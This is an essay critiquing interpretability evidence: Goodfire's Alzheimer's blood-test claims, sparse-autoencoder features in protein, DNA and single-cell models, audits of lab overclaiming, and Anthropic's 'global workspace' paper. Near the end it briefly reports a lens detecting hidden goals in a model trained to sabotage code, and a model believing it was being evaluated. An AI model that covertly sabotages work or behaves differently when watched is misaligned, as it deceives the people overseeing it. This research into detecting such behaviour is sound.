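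The evidence that the predictions rely on length is better, because Goodfire traced the predictions instead of only checking what information was present. But gradient attribution is an estimate and does not replace an intervention. The features that seem to represent length may also track something that varies with it, such as methylation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, report that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter than those with a lot.

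Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, an account for potential customers, mentions ablating the main signals in the network to look for subtler ones, but gives no results. A direct test would be to select fragments so that patients and controls have the same distribution of lengths, then run the full system again. If the system relies on length, it should perform much worse on these fragments, and scrambling the methylation tags without changing the lengths should reduce its performance less.

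The simple classifier can't settle this second claim. It shows that length helps separate these patients from these controls, but Pleiades could be making similar predictions in another way.

To support the third claim, Goodfire also points out that some of the 11 measurements come from regions near genes with known or plausible links to Alzheimer's. This is weak evidence because all 354 candidate regions came from cell types the researchers chose for their relevance to the disease. Eleven regions picked at random from those 354 might also lie near such genes, and Goodfire doesn't report that comparison.

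### Other reasons the fragments might differ

Blood handling is probably the most serious rival explanation. White blood cells start to burst in the tube after a blood draw, and their DNA mixes with the DNA that was already circulating. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* reports that, in 219 clinical samples, DNA fragments were shorter in blood processed immediately than in archived samples. The DNA extraction kit also affected fragment size. If patients gave blood at a busy memory clinic and controls at a research unit that processed samples immediately, their fragments might differ for reasons unrelated to Alzheimer's.

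Good practice can prevent much of this. The same study compared three careful collection protocols in 23 healthy volunteers and found no significant differences in fragment size, even though one allowed a 72-hour delay in preservative tubes.

Meals also affect fragment length. Liu and colleagues describe a study of healthy people in which the proportion of short fragments rose significantly within 30 minutes of eating, then showed the opposite trend after two hours. If patients and controls followed different fasting instructions, their fragment lengths might therefore differ.

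Goodfire took a sensible precaution against technical differences by ranking the 354 regions within each person on each measure of length and using the ranks instead of the lengths. Suppose three regions have average lengths of 160, 165 and 170 letters. If a delay in processing adds 5 letters to all three, their ranks stay the same. The ranking also uses no information about other people or their diagnoses, so it can't create a false signal the way the batch adjustment did in the cancer microbiome study. But ranking only removes effects that leave the order of the regions unchanged. Enzymes cut loosely packed DNA more easily, and each type of cell packs its DNA differently, so blood cells that burst in the tube could affect some regions more than others.

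Sequencing could cause similar problems if the laboratory ran most of the patients' samples in one batch and most of the controls' in another.

Age is less likely to explain the pattern in the training group, because patients and controls were well matched, but it could still affect the result in OPTIMA. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, a study of 1,446 people, found that the distribution of fragment sizes changes with age. If the patients in OPTIMA were older than the controls, a classifier that partly tracked ageing would look better at detecting Alzheimer's than it was.

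Other illnesses and patients' medicines could also alter the fragments. Goodfire tested its final classifier on a Parkinson's dataset, got an AUROC of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.62), and suggested that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. A classifier that relied on an artefact could also produce this result. For example, if it relied on a longer delay before the Oxford patients' blood was processed, it would be useless on a Parkinson's dataset in which the delay was the same for everyone.

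Comparing Alzheimer's patients with people whose memory problems have other causes would be more informative. Stroke is an obvious candidate because *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) reports differences in cell-free DNA fragments between 48 stroke patients and 20 healthy people.

### How independent the second cohort is

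The training and test groups both came from Oxford, since OPTIMA is the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing. But they were separate groups of people, and Goodfire says they differed in age, method of diagnosis, and possibly how staff collected and sequenced the samples. These differences make the test harder, because a classifier that had learned a quirk of a few sequencing runs in the first group should have failed on the second.

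The second cohort gives less protection against problems that both cohorts share. Both had limited geographic and demographic variety, and the same team analysed them. If both studies recruited patients through clinics and controls from volunteers, any resulting difference in blood handling could appear in both. Goodfire doesn't say whether it fixed all its choices, such as the seven measures of length, before looking at the OPTIMA results. If it tried other versions first, 0.78 would be too high.

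Results from other studies are mixed. Liu and colleagues describe an exploratory study in which Alzheimer's patients had about as much cell-free DNA as healthy older people, but significantly less of it at the peaks near fragment lengths of 166 and 500 letters. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 controls and found median fragment lengths of 167 and 165 letters, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.451). This suggests there is no large, simple difference that any laboratory would notice. It doesn't refute Goodfire's result, because lengths could differ in particular regions without changing the overall median.

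### Studies that would decide

A larger cohort would be the most useful next step. Goodfire and Prima Mente would first fix the 11 measurements, their weights and the score that counts as positive. Several hospitals would then collect blood from patients and controls using the same tubes, time limits and fasting rules. The laboratory would mix patients and controls in every sequencing run, and the people calculating the scores would not know the diagnoses. With 250 people, an AUROC of 0.78 would have a margin of error of about 0.06. Some biomarker studies are much larger. UNM Rainforest Innovations (2026), a university technology-transfer office, reports that researchers validated a blood test based on circular RNA, another kind of genetic material, in nearly 2,400 people from three cohorts.

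A cheaper experiment would show how much delays in processing blood affect the classifier's score. Researchers could split each person's blood between tubes and process them after one, six and 24 hours. If waiting changed the score by as much as the typical difference between patients and controls, the original result would be in serious doubt.

Even a real signal might not make a useful test. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUROC of 0.78 can detect about 71% of patients while correctly clearing about 71% of everyone else. Among 1,000 older people of whom 100 have Alzheimer's, it would find 71 patients and give 261 others a false alarm, so only about one positive result in five would be correct. It would also have to compete with existing tests. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared another blood test for use in diagnosing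 Alzheimer's, the third according to the Alzheimer's Association (2026). Fragment length could still be useful if adding it to those tests improved them, so a new cohort study should measure whether it does.

A successful cohort study would establish a biomarker, but explaining why it works would require finding out how the fragments arise. Several enzymes cut cell-free DNA, including DNASE1 and DNASE1L3, and Liu and colleagues report that a genetic variant that weakens DNASE1 increases the proportion of long fragments in the blood. Patients may therefore have different enzyme activity, which a laboratory can measure in their plasma. Alternatively, different cells may be dying, or the same cells may pack their DNA differently. To test these explanations, researchers could grow neurons and immune cells from patients and from healthy people, make the cells die under controlled conditions, and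 sequence the DNA they release. If the disease changes how cells pack or cut their DNA, DNA from the patients' cells should show the same shifts in the same regions as DNA from their blood. If the enzymes are responsible, restoring normal enzyme activity should reverse those shifts.

### A "first major finding" and its follow-up

In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced $150 million in new funding and called the Alzheimer's work the "first major finding" of its kind. Goodfire's product page makes the same claim and describes the classifier as "validated on an independent cohort".

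Goodfire's technical write-up is much more cautious. It calls the study an early proof of concept and warns that interpretability can identify what drives a model's predictions but "not whether those features reflect underlying disease biology or artifacts of data collection". In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, called the work a pilot study that needed more cohorts. He also called it "one of the first examples, maybe the first example" of learning something new by studying a model.

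The cautious version fits the evidence better. "Validated" is accurate only in that the classifier did better than chance on 25 new people, and "major" is premature while the signal could still come from how the blood was handled. Goodfire also wrote that the existing literature had not linked Alzheimer's to fragment length, but the exploratory study that Liu and colleagues describe had already reported such a link. Goodfire can more reasonably claim to be early in using length systematically to detect the disease.

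Goodfire expected methylation to dominate, but interpreting Pleiades led it to prioritise length instead. Cancer researchers had already shown that length could be useful, so someone could have tried the same 2,478 measurements on Alzheimer's patients without interpreting a neural network. The study is a good example of what Goodfire calls "hypothesis triage", using a model to decide which ideas to test first.

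Goodfire says in its write-up that validation in larger cohorts is under way. In its account for customers, it says that the biomarkers are undergoing experimental validation and promises a publication. In the podcast interview, Balsam said only that the company was considering wet-lab work. By early December 2026, neither company appeared to have published results from a larger cohort. The abstract of *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a paper on Pleiades at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, mentions cell-free DNA but no result for Alzheimer's.

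Prima Mente has ways to collect the missing evidence. According to GEN, the company is using Pleiades in a clinical study called SANDBOX at 15 sites in the UK, and is running long-term studies that include blood and brain tissue. Samples from 15 sites would make it much easier to tell a sign of Alzheimer's from an effect of how one city handles blood samples.

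## Comparing what biological models have learned with laboratory data

Pleiades is one of many networks trained on biological data. Others learn from proteins, whole genomes, or measurements of which genes are active in single cells. These models are useful for testing interpretability methods because biologists have catalogued much of what the models could have learned. The Swiss-Prot database, for example, records which parts of a protein bind metals or carry out its chemical reaction, whereas nobody has a complete list of the concepts a language model ought to represent. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) compares the use of such records with earlier work on chess and Othello, where researchers could check features against the state of the game.

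Biologists have also turned down thousands of genes, one at a time, and recorded how cells responded. A claim about a feature can therefore face three kinds of check:

1. The feature matches what a database already records.
2. It predicts the results of experiments that somebody has already done.
3. It predicts the result of a new experiment, which somebody then runs.

Researchers can often pass the first check by searching thousands of features for a good match. A new experiment is much harder to pass by luck or by adjusting the label, because researchers make the prediction before the result exists.

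### How InterPLM scored its matches

Simon and Zou studied a small version of ESM-2, a model that learns to fill in missing amino acids, the units that make up a protein. They trained an SAE on each of its six layers, and each SAE represented the activity of its layer's 320 neurons with 10,240 features. They compared these features with 433 kinds of label from Swiss-Prot.

Their score, F1, is high only when precision and recall are both high:

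F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Simon and Zou also changed how they counted recall. One feature is active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a stretch of protein hundreds of amino acids long. It is never active elsewhere in the test set, so its precision is 1, but it covers only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids, which would give an F1 of about 0.02. They instead counted the share of domains in which the feature was active at all, which raised its recall and its F1 to 1. The change is sensible because two characteristic amino acids can be enough to identify a domain, but a high score doesn't show that a feature marks the whole domain.

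A feature counted as a match if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. One layer had 2,548 matching features, while no layer had more than 46 matching neurons. These raw counts exaggerate the SAE's advantage because it has 32 times as many features as there are neurons. The counts amount to about 25% of the features and 14% of the neurons in a layer. The features also covered much more biology, matching up to 143 kinds of label, compared with 15 for neurons.

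### What the matches have to beat

With 10,240 features and 433 labels, some good matches could occur by chance. The second set of proteins protects against this, and Simon and Zou also repeated the analysis on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. None of the shuffled copy's features matched a biological concept, although hundreds tracked individual amino acids, which are part of the input. This difference between the original and shuffled models is much clearer than the one Heap and colleagues found between trained and random language models, and it is good evidence that the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned.

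*RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model trained to fold proteins, uses a different baseline, an untrained SAE of the same size. A feature gets a label only if it predicts that label on new proteins better than the untrained SAE does. By this rule, 13.7% of the trained SAE's features got labels, compared with 1.1% of the untrained SAE's. Both SAEs were applied to the trained network, so the comparison shows that training the SAE helped, but not how many of the matches depend on the network's training.

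The largest collection of features comes from Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity trained on tens of millions of cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained an SAE on every layer of both models and found 82,525 features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and tested whether they included more genes than expected by chance from any known group in five databases of pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. Depending on the layer, 29 to 59% of features matched at least one group after correction for multiple comparisons.

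The chance baseline is a random list of genes, which is easy to beat. Genes active in the same cells often do related jobs, so a list of genes whose activity rises and falls together could also match a group. The result shows that the features are organised, but not how much of that organisation Geneformer added to its input, because Kendiukhov reports no comparison with a random network. Each matched Geneformer feature also had about eight matching groups on average, so a label such as "DNA repair" may be one of several that fit the same 20 genes.

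Kendiukhov also zeroed 50 well-labelled features in one layer of Geneformer. The median feature affected predictions for genes in its own group 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. Some difference was likely, because each feature was labelled from the genes on which it was most active, and zeroing a feature has a direct effect only where it is active. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, so the two effects were about equal. But Kendiukhov had not kept the original activity levels for scGPT and gave every gene the same value, so that result is weak evidence about the model.

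### A virus detector in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute, trained on 9.3 trillion letters from all domains of life. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, several of them from Goodfire, trained an SAE with 32,768 features on one layer of the model (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2025 preprint). They usually started from a concept, ran sequences with and without it through the model, and looked for the features whose average activity differed most. They found features for the coding parts of genes, the boundaries of those parts, and common shapes in the proteins that genes encode.

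A search like this always finds a best match, so the evidence is how well that match performs on other sequences. Brixi and colleagues calculated F1 scores for the gene-structure features on 1,000 human genes. One feature marks the start of an exon, a stretch of a gene that the cell keeps when it edits the gene's message. For this feature, they counted the first 25 letters of the exon as correct, based on where the feature tended to be active. Defining correct answers by the feature's own activity tends to raise its score.

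Other comparisons were broader. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes a large-scale comparison with known biological concepts, scored with InterPLM's version of F1. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAE features were more interpretable than Evo 2's raw activations on 42 of 55 tests.

One feature in Evo 2 tracks prophages, viral genomes that have inserted themselves into bacterial DNA. It is also active on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. When Brixi and colleagues scrambled the spacers, the feature stayed active. When they instead scrambled the repeats, using a different random sequence each time, its usual activity pattern disappeared. They concluded that Evo 2 had learned to associate spacers with viruses and had not simply memorised viral sequences. The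 experiment also shows a limit of the prophage label, since the feature is active on random, non-viral sequences placed between CRISPR repeats.

Because Evo 2 is open, outsiders could test the feature. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested it on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. It identified the prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy in others. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, the specialised tool whose annotations Brixi and colleagues had used to find the feature, scored about 0.79. The feature is therefore real and fairly general, but geNomad is better at finding prophages.

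Some of the apparent errors may be gaps in the reference data. The models in the LAMBDA study flagged 305 candidate regions that were missing from the reference list. The researchers reviewed them manually and judged 22 to be likely viruses and another 92 to be possible ones. In InterPLM, one feature was strongly active on a protein that lacked the expected Swiss-Prot label, but another database, InterPro, already listed that label for it. Such a feature can help complete a database without adding to what biologists know.

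### Comparing Geneformer with gene-silencing experiments

Matching genes to known groups can't show whether a model has learned which genes control which. Two genes may be active in the same cells because one controls the other, or because a third controls both. Experiments can distinguish between these possibilities. In CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), biologists reduce the activity of one chosen gene and measure what happens to the others.

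Kendiukhov used published CRISPRi data from a line of human leukaemia cells to test Geneformer:

1. The test covered 100 genes that the biologists had turned down. Of these, 48 encode transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down, and a database called TRRUST lists some of the genes each one controls.
2. For each of the 100, Kendiukhov fed the measured gene activity of 20 altered cells into Geneformer and looked for features that responded differently than they did in unaltered cells.
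3. For each transcription factor, Kendiukhov then checked whether the top genes of those features included more of its known targets than chance would explain.

Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of 100 cases. But the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%), far below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success. Training the SAE on more varied cells raised the number to 5 (10.4%), but none of the original three was among them. This looks a lot like noise, since two or three of the 48 could pass by chance if each test used the usual 5% threshold.

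Kendiukhov concludes that the models have learned which genes work together but very little about which genes control others. This is plausible and agrees with a companion study of the attention layers in both models. Kendiukhov also concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer and not in the SAE or its training data. This is harder to establish, because on average only 2.5 features responded to each altered gene, 20 cells is a small sample, and TRRUST lists only a fraction of the real targets. As a positive control, researchers could run the third step directly on the measured gene activity, without Geneformer. If this also identified the known targets of only a few transcription factors, the low score would be weak evidence about the model.

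The test was also easier than predicting the outcome, because Geneformer received the altered cells as input. To test prediction, researchers would give it unaltered cells, turn down the gene in the input, and compare its predictions with what the biologists measured.

### Tracing 4,065 features instead of 30

In an earlier study of circuits in these models, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov zeroed features one at a time and recorded which later features changed. The study covered only 30 features per layer, chosen because they had good labels. This selection introduces annotation bias, and Kendiukhov warned that the results might not hold for other features. Kendiukhov also reported that 98.7% of the gene pairs implied by the circuits were "novel", but cautioned that this mostly reflects gaps in the databases.

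Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, then traced every active feature in layer 5 of Geneformer.

| | Chosen features | All active features |
|---|---|---|
| Features traced | 30 | 4,065 |
| Connections found | 52,116 | 1,393,850 |
| Average connections per feature | 1,737 | 343 |
| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Cells per feature | 200 | 20 |

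The chosen features had about five times as many measured connections as the average feature, but most of that gap comes from measuring them across more layers. Per layer measured, the chosen features average about 145 connections and features overall average about 114. Even this comparison is rough because the number of cells also differed.

More importantly, eight of the 20 most connected features, or hubs, had no label, including the third most connected, so the earlier method could never have selected them. The map built only from labelled features therefore left out some of the layer's most influential parts, even though it had seemed to show how the layer works.

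Kendiukhov goes further in the abstract and says that the 40% of hubs without labels demonstrate systematic bias. The baseline doesn't support a strong reading of that figure. About 46% of all features in the layer are unlabelled, so a random 20 would include about nine of them. The paper's own analysis of the top 20 and top 100 also shows that unlabelled features are about as likely to be hubs as labelled ones. That is a good reason to stop ignoring them, but it doesn't suggest that the most important features are especially mysterious or that they hold undiscovered biology.

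The number of connections needs a baseline too. Of about 56 million possible connections, roughly 2.5% passed the threshold. Removing random directions of the same size would show how many connections appear after any disturbance.

The same paper reports that zeroing three related features together had only 59% of the effect expected from adding up their separate effects, which Kendiukhov calls redundancy. Genetics suggests another explanation. Deleting two genes that act one after the other in a single pathway is often no worse than deleting one, although each is essential, whereas deleting two genes that back each other up is usually much worse than the separate deletions suggest. The three features in each set came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so they could be successive steps in one process. In that case the result would indicate dependence, which is nearly the opposite of redundancy.

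Kendiukhov also amplified Geneformer features linked to cell development, and reports that all three tested in the last layer pushed cell states towards maturity. These cell states were Geneformer's predictions, and they shifted by only about 0.001 to 0.003 on a measure of similarity. The experiment is therefore evidence about how Geneformer represents development, not about real cells.

### Taking a feature's prediction to the laboratory

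One feature in InterPLM is a good candidate for the third kind of check. It is active on amino acids next to the places where certain enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Most of the proteins that activate it have no binding sites marked in Swiss-Prot, so Simon and Zou used the feature to suggest where the sites are. They say these suggestions still need validation.

A biologist could change the suggested amino acids one at a time and measure whether the enzyme still binds the sugar. Changing nearby amino acids on which the feature is inactive would be a negative control. The feature's predictions would also need to be compared with those from sequence alignment, since biologists can often guess a binding site by aligning the protein with a better-known relative. If both methods got eight sites out of ten right, the feature would have found real sites but been no more accurate than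 the older method.

Neither InterPLM nor the atlas of Geneformer and scGPT includes laboratory tests of its own, so neither shows how often such tests confirm predictions of this kind. Goodfire describes its attempts to steer Evo 2 towards new protein structures as early work. Its Alzheimer's study went further and tested a classifier inspired by a model's features on 25 new people.

Evo 2 has been tested in the laboratory as a tool for designing DNA. Brixi and colleagues used it to design DNA that would be open in some places and tightly packed in others. Evo 2 generated several pieces of 128 letters, two other models, Enformer and Borzoi, predicted how open each would be, and a program kept the best and repeated the process. The researchers used the pattern of open stretches to write short messages in Morse code. In the preprint, they judged the designs with the same two models used to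 select them. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, reports experimentally validated patterns. This is a success for the design method, but SAE features played no part in choosing the sequences, so the experiments don't test whether the labels given to those features are correct.

To judge what interpretability adds, researchers would need to know how often experiments confirm predictions based on a model's features, and how often they confirm predictions made without those features.

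### Whether DNA is enough

Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist who co-wrote the re-analysis of the cancer microbiome data, argues in *AI badly needs a dose of skepticism* that some claims about DNA models are implausible from the start. Heart cells, neurons and skin cells contain identical DNA but behave very differently, so he says a model given only DNA can't predict how a gene will behave in a particular cell. He also calls the claims largely unfalsifiable, because billions of mutations are possible and nobody will test most of them.

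In the Evo 2 preprint, Brixi and colleagues concede part of the first point, saying that the model has no explicit way to take a cell's epigenetic state into account. They also point to a partial answer in Enformer and Borzoi, which learned from measurements made in different types of human and mouse cell and predict how open DNA is in each type. The DNA is the same in each case, and the missing context comes from the training data. Geneformer avoids the objection because its input is the activity of genes in a particular cell.

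Some effects also depend much less on the type of cell. Deleting one letter from a gene can garble the rest of the protein in every cell that makes it. Salzberg's objection is therefore strong against a claim that Evo 2 can predict from sequence alone when a gene will be active in the heart, but much weaker against a claim that it can detect a mutation that breaks a protein.

His second point is overstated, because a fair sample of mutations, rather than billions, is enough to find out whether a model is unreliable. Laboratories can now measure the effects of thousands of mutations in one experiment. Brixi and colleagues compared Evo 2's predictions with the measured effects of 3,893 single-letter changes in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. A smaller version of the model, which had not been trained on such measurements, reached an AUROC of 0.89.

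Much of what Evo 2 gets right about mutations may be information that biologists could already get by comparing species. On a separate set of harmful and harmless single-letter changes in the coding parts of genes, the largest Evo 2 model had an AUROC of 0.84. PhyloP, a simple baseline that scores how little a position in the genome has changed during evolution, reached 0.86. Outside the coding parts, Evo 2 did slightly better than PhyloP, at 0.987 against 0.977.

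Salzberg says he is still waiting for a DNA model to produce something that wasn't already known. The label that InterPLM's feature supplied for Swiss-Prot wouldn't qualify even if ESM-2 were a DNA model instead of a protein model, because InterPro already had it. A much better answer would be a binding site that no database listed, predicted from a feature and then confirmed in the laboratory.

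## Comparing a lab's wording with the tests it ran

Salzberg's complaint about DNA models is one version of a wider criticism that AI labs report findings as established before anyone has tested them properly. Anthropic and Goodfire publish much of their interpretability research on their own websites, where no outside reviewer can insist on another control or a more cautious title. The lab also picks the examples, and outsiders can't check them if the model's weights are private. The paper may describe its limitations at length, but many more people read the headline, the company's summary or a news story based on the summary.

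In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (The Intrinsic Perspective), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a similar argument about a July 2026 Anthropic paper. He wrote that "the difference between press releases and research is getting thinner and thinner". He also complained that the paper was too big for a commentator to address both fully and promptly.

Nobody disputes that labs publish this way, but it is harder to establish how often their wording goes beyond their evidence. Several audits have tried to measure that frequency or something close to it.

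### What the audits measured

The audit in *Position*, by Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu, deals most directly with claims about mechanisms. They examined ten interpretability papers and asked whether each one stated the assumptions behind its causal claims. One assumption behind activation patching, for example, is that the patch doesn't work through a dormant pathway. None of the papers had a section setting out such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a good score, such as how well a circuit imitates the full model, as if it established the cause, and three more did so partly.

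Lin and Liu chose these papers by hand, and only one person coded them. The rubric was also so strict that no paper got credit for a test that could have proved its claims wrong, even though Templeton and colleagues ran steering experiments that could have contradicted their labels.

Two people then coded 30 papers, seeing only each paper's title, abstract, topic, venue and year. Again, they recorded no section on assumptions in any paper. Lin and Liu call this result robust, but it means very little because the coders could not have seen such a section. The coders judged that 19 or 26 papers treated a score as proof of a cause, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. They also disagreed a lot about whether papers disclosed their assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

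Of the ten papers in the audit, two came from Anthropic's website and eight appeared at conferences or workshops. Those eight include three of the five papers that most clearly treated a score as proof of a cause. The habit isn't specific to labs that publish their own work, and peer review evidently didn't remove it.

In *From Claim to Check*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims about AI models' performance, safety and reliability, taken from 16 documents by 12 developers. Chaudhury asked whether an outsider could check each claim using only what the developer had released alongside it. About 13 of the claims (21%) passed. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests and lack of access to what outsiders would need to repeat them. A claim that fails this check may still be true, and the sample is small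 and not specific to interpretability. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule assessed 412 claims from benchmark reports and model cards (short documents that accompany a model), and rated 38.1% of all the claims as well supported, but only 26.3% of those about safety.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory studied explainable AI, a broad field whose methods are supposed to help people understand a model's decisions. Their database search found 18,254 papers, of which 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. They reviewed those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested their explanations on people.

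The title of this audit of unsupported claims goes well beyond what its search can support. The team did not review the other 18,001 papers, and its search terms did not include "study" or "participants", so it could have missed an abstract describing "a user study with 40 participants". Among the on-topic papers the team did review, the rate was 54%. An earlier review that Suh and colleagues cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that about one in five had tested with users. The true rate for the field is probably far above 0.7%. MIT Lincoln Laboratory nevertheless repeated that figure in a news article, which gives the number of papers as 126 instead of 128.

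Testing on people also wouldn't settle most claims about circuits, because people can find a wrong explanation perfectly clear.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) rated four families of methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. No family met all three standards. Sparse autoencoders got "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction but failed on reproducibility, partly because the features they find depend on their training data. For example, a refusal feature found with chat data didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Probes did best, with one pass and two maybes, while explanations based on attention patterns failed all three. Concept bottleneck models, which make a network work through concepts that experts have named, passed on falsifiability but failed on prediction.

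These ratings are informed opinions, since Lee and colleagues don't describe a procedure for assigning them. They also apply to whole families of methods, so a careful study can be much better than average for its method.

None of these audits compares companies with universities, so they don't show that labs overclaim more than other researchers do. They also can't show whether a particular claim is sound. A reader has to judge that by comparing the claim with the experiments behind it.

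### Five things to look for

1. Find the main claim in the title, the abstract and the lab's summary for general readers. These can differ, as when Goodfire called the same Alzheimer's work a hypothesis in one document and a "major finding" in another.
2. Look at the verb to see what evidence the claim needs. "Encodes" is only a claim that information is present, while "uses" needs an intervention and "discovers", when the subject is biology, needs evidence from outside the model. "Suggests" promises much less than any of these.
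3. Find the experiment behind the verb and ask what result would have contradicted the claim.
4. Check how the researchers selected their examples. A success rate on a random sample is much more informative than several good illustrations.
5. Read the limitations section and see whether the title is still accurate afterwards.

### A "global workspace" in Claude

The paper that Hoel criticised, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is a good one for practising this comparison. Anthropic also published a summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that many systems in the brain can read. The paper argues that Claude has something similar, called the J-space, which is a small set of activation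 patterns, each linked to a word.

The researchers found these patterns with a tool called the Jacobian lens. They took the activations *h* at one layer and calculated how a small change in *h* would affect the model's final layer, at that position in the text and at later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gave a matrix, *J*. The lens then scores every word in the model's vocabulary:

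scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Here norm rescales the result, *W* converts it into a score for each word, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are the ones that *h* tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

| Wording | Experiment behind it | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Representations "form a global workspace" (title) | Tests of five properties that scientists associate with conscious access | Too strong, since the introduction claims only an analogy |
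| Claude reports what is in its J-space (summary) | Replacing the "soccer" pattern with "rugby" makes Claude say it was thinking of rugby | Weak test |
| Claude "uses" its J-space for reasoning (summary) | Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the number of legs from 8 to 6 | Good fit for the prompts tested |
| Without it, Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" (summary) | Deleting the most active patterns ruins multi-step reasoning and harms summaries and rhyming poems | Broader than the tasks tested |
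| The lens "can reveal a model's malicious goals" (summary) | Words such as "secretly" appear in a model trained to sabotage code, but not in an unmodified one | Good fit, though the researchers knew which model was bad |

The first of the five properties is that the model can put the information into words. The researchers searched for patterns with this property, so finding it was no surprise. Their evidence has to come from the other four: the model can control the patterns, reason with them, use them flexibly, and do without them for routine processing.

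The soccer experiment has the same problem. Claude silently chose a sport, the lens showed "soccer", and the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby". Anthropic argues that Claude would still have said "soccer" if the J-space only recorded a decision made elsewhere. But the researchers had identified the "rugby" pattern by its tendency to make Claude say "rugby", so adding it could produce that answer even if Claude normally makes the choice elsewhere.

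The spider experiment is a much better test. Researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and replaced the internal "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern. The "ant" pattern tends to make Claude say "ant", but Claude answered "6", so later layers had apparently looked up the number of legs for an ant. In another test, replacing the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern made Claude give the correct answers for China to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency.

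The researchers also gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with "French". Claude then changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. If the edit had just pushed Claude towards anything French, the continuation should have changed too. These experiments could easily have failed, so "uses" is a fair verb for what happened on these prompts. The summary mostly presents single examples, so readers would need the success rates in the full paper to judge how general the effect is.

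The deletion experiment shows how a summary can make a stronger claim than the paper it describes. The paper's introduction says that the model "struggles" with complex internal reasoning when the J-space is suppressed, while the summary says the model lost its higher-order functions altogether. Performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, and summaries and rhyming poems became worse than those of a much smaller model, but fluency, multiple-choice answers and finding facts in a passage were about as good as before. Readers can check whether the researchers also deleted an equally large set of other patterns as a control, because difficult tasks may be more sensitive to any damage.

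The comparison with consciousness caused the most confusion. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, says that both admirers and critics often thought Anthropic was claiming its models are conscious. Anthropic's paper takes no position on whether models have subjective experience. It also lists ways the models differ from the brain, including that they lack separate input processors and feedback loops. But its title reflects none of this, and its first paragraph is about the human mind.

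Some of the stronger wording came from the lab rather than from news coverage. Anthropic says in its summary that the lens can read some of Claude's hidden thoughts "directly", so Martindale's (2026) headline, *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*, reflects the lab's own claim even though it sounds like an exaggeration.

Hoel mainly objects that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. That would be a serious problem for a claim that Claude is conscious. It has much less force against the claim that Claude uses the J-space for reasoning, because the researchers ran a test that could have counted against that claim. Claude could still have answered "8" after they replaced the spider.

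### What labs can say in their defence

Anthropic does state many of its caveats plainly. The workspace paper says that the lens is an imperfect tool, that it mainly finds concepts that fit in a single token, and that its results are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) word their findings even more carefully in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. They say the descriptions read as "plausible interpretations", acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward accuracy about the model's internals, and check their case studies with other methods. Even so, they write that Claude "believed" it was being evaluated.

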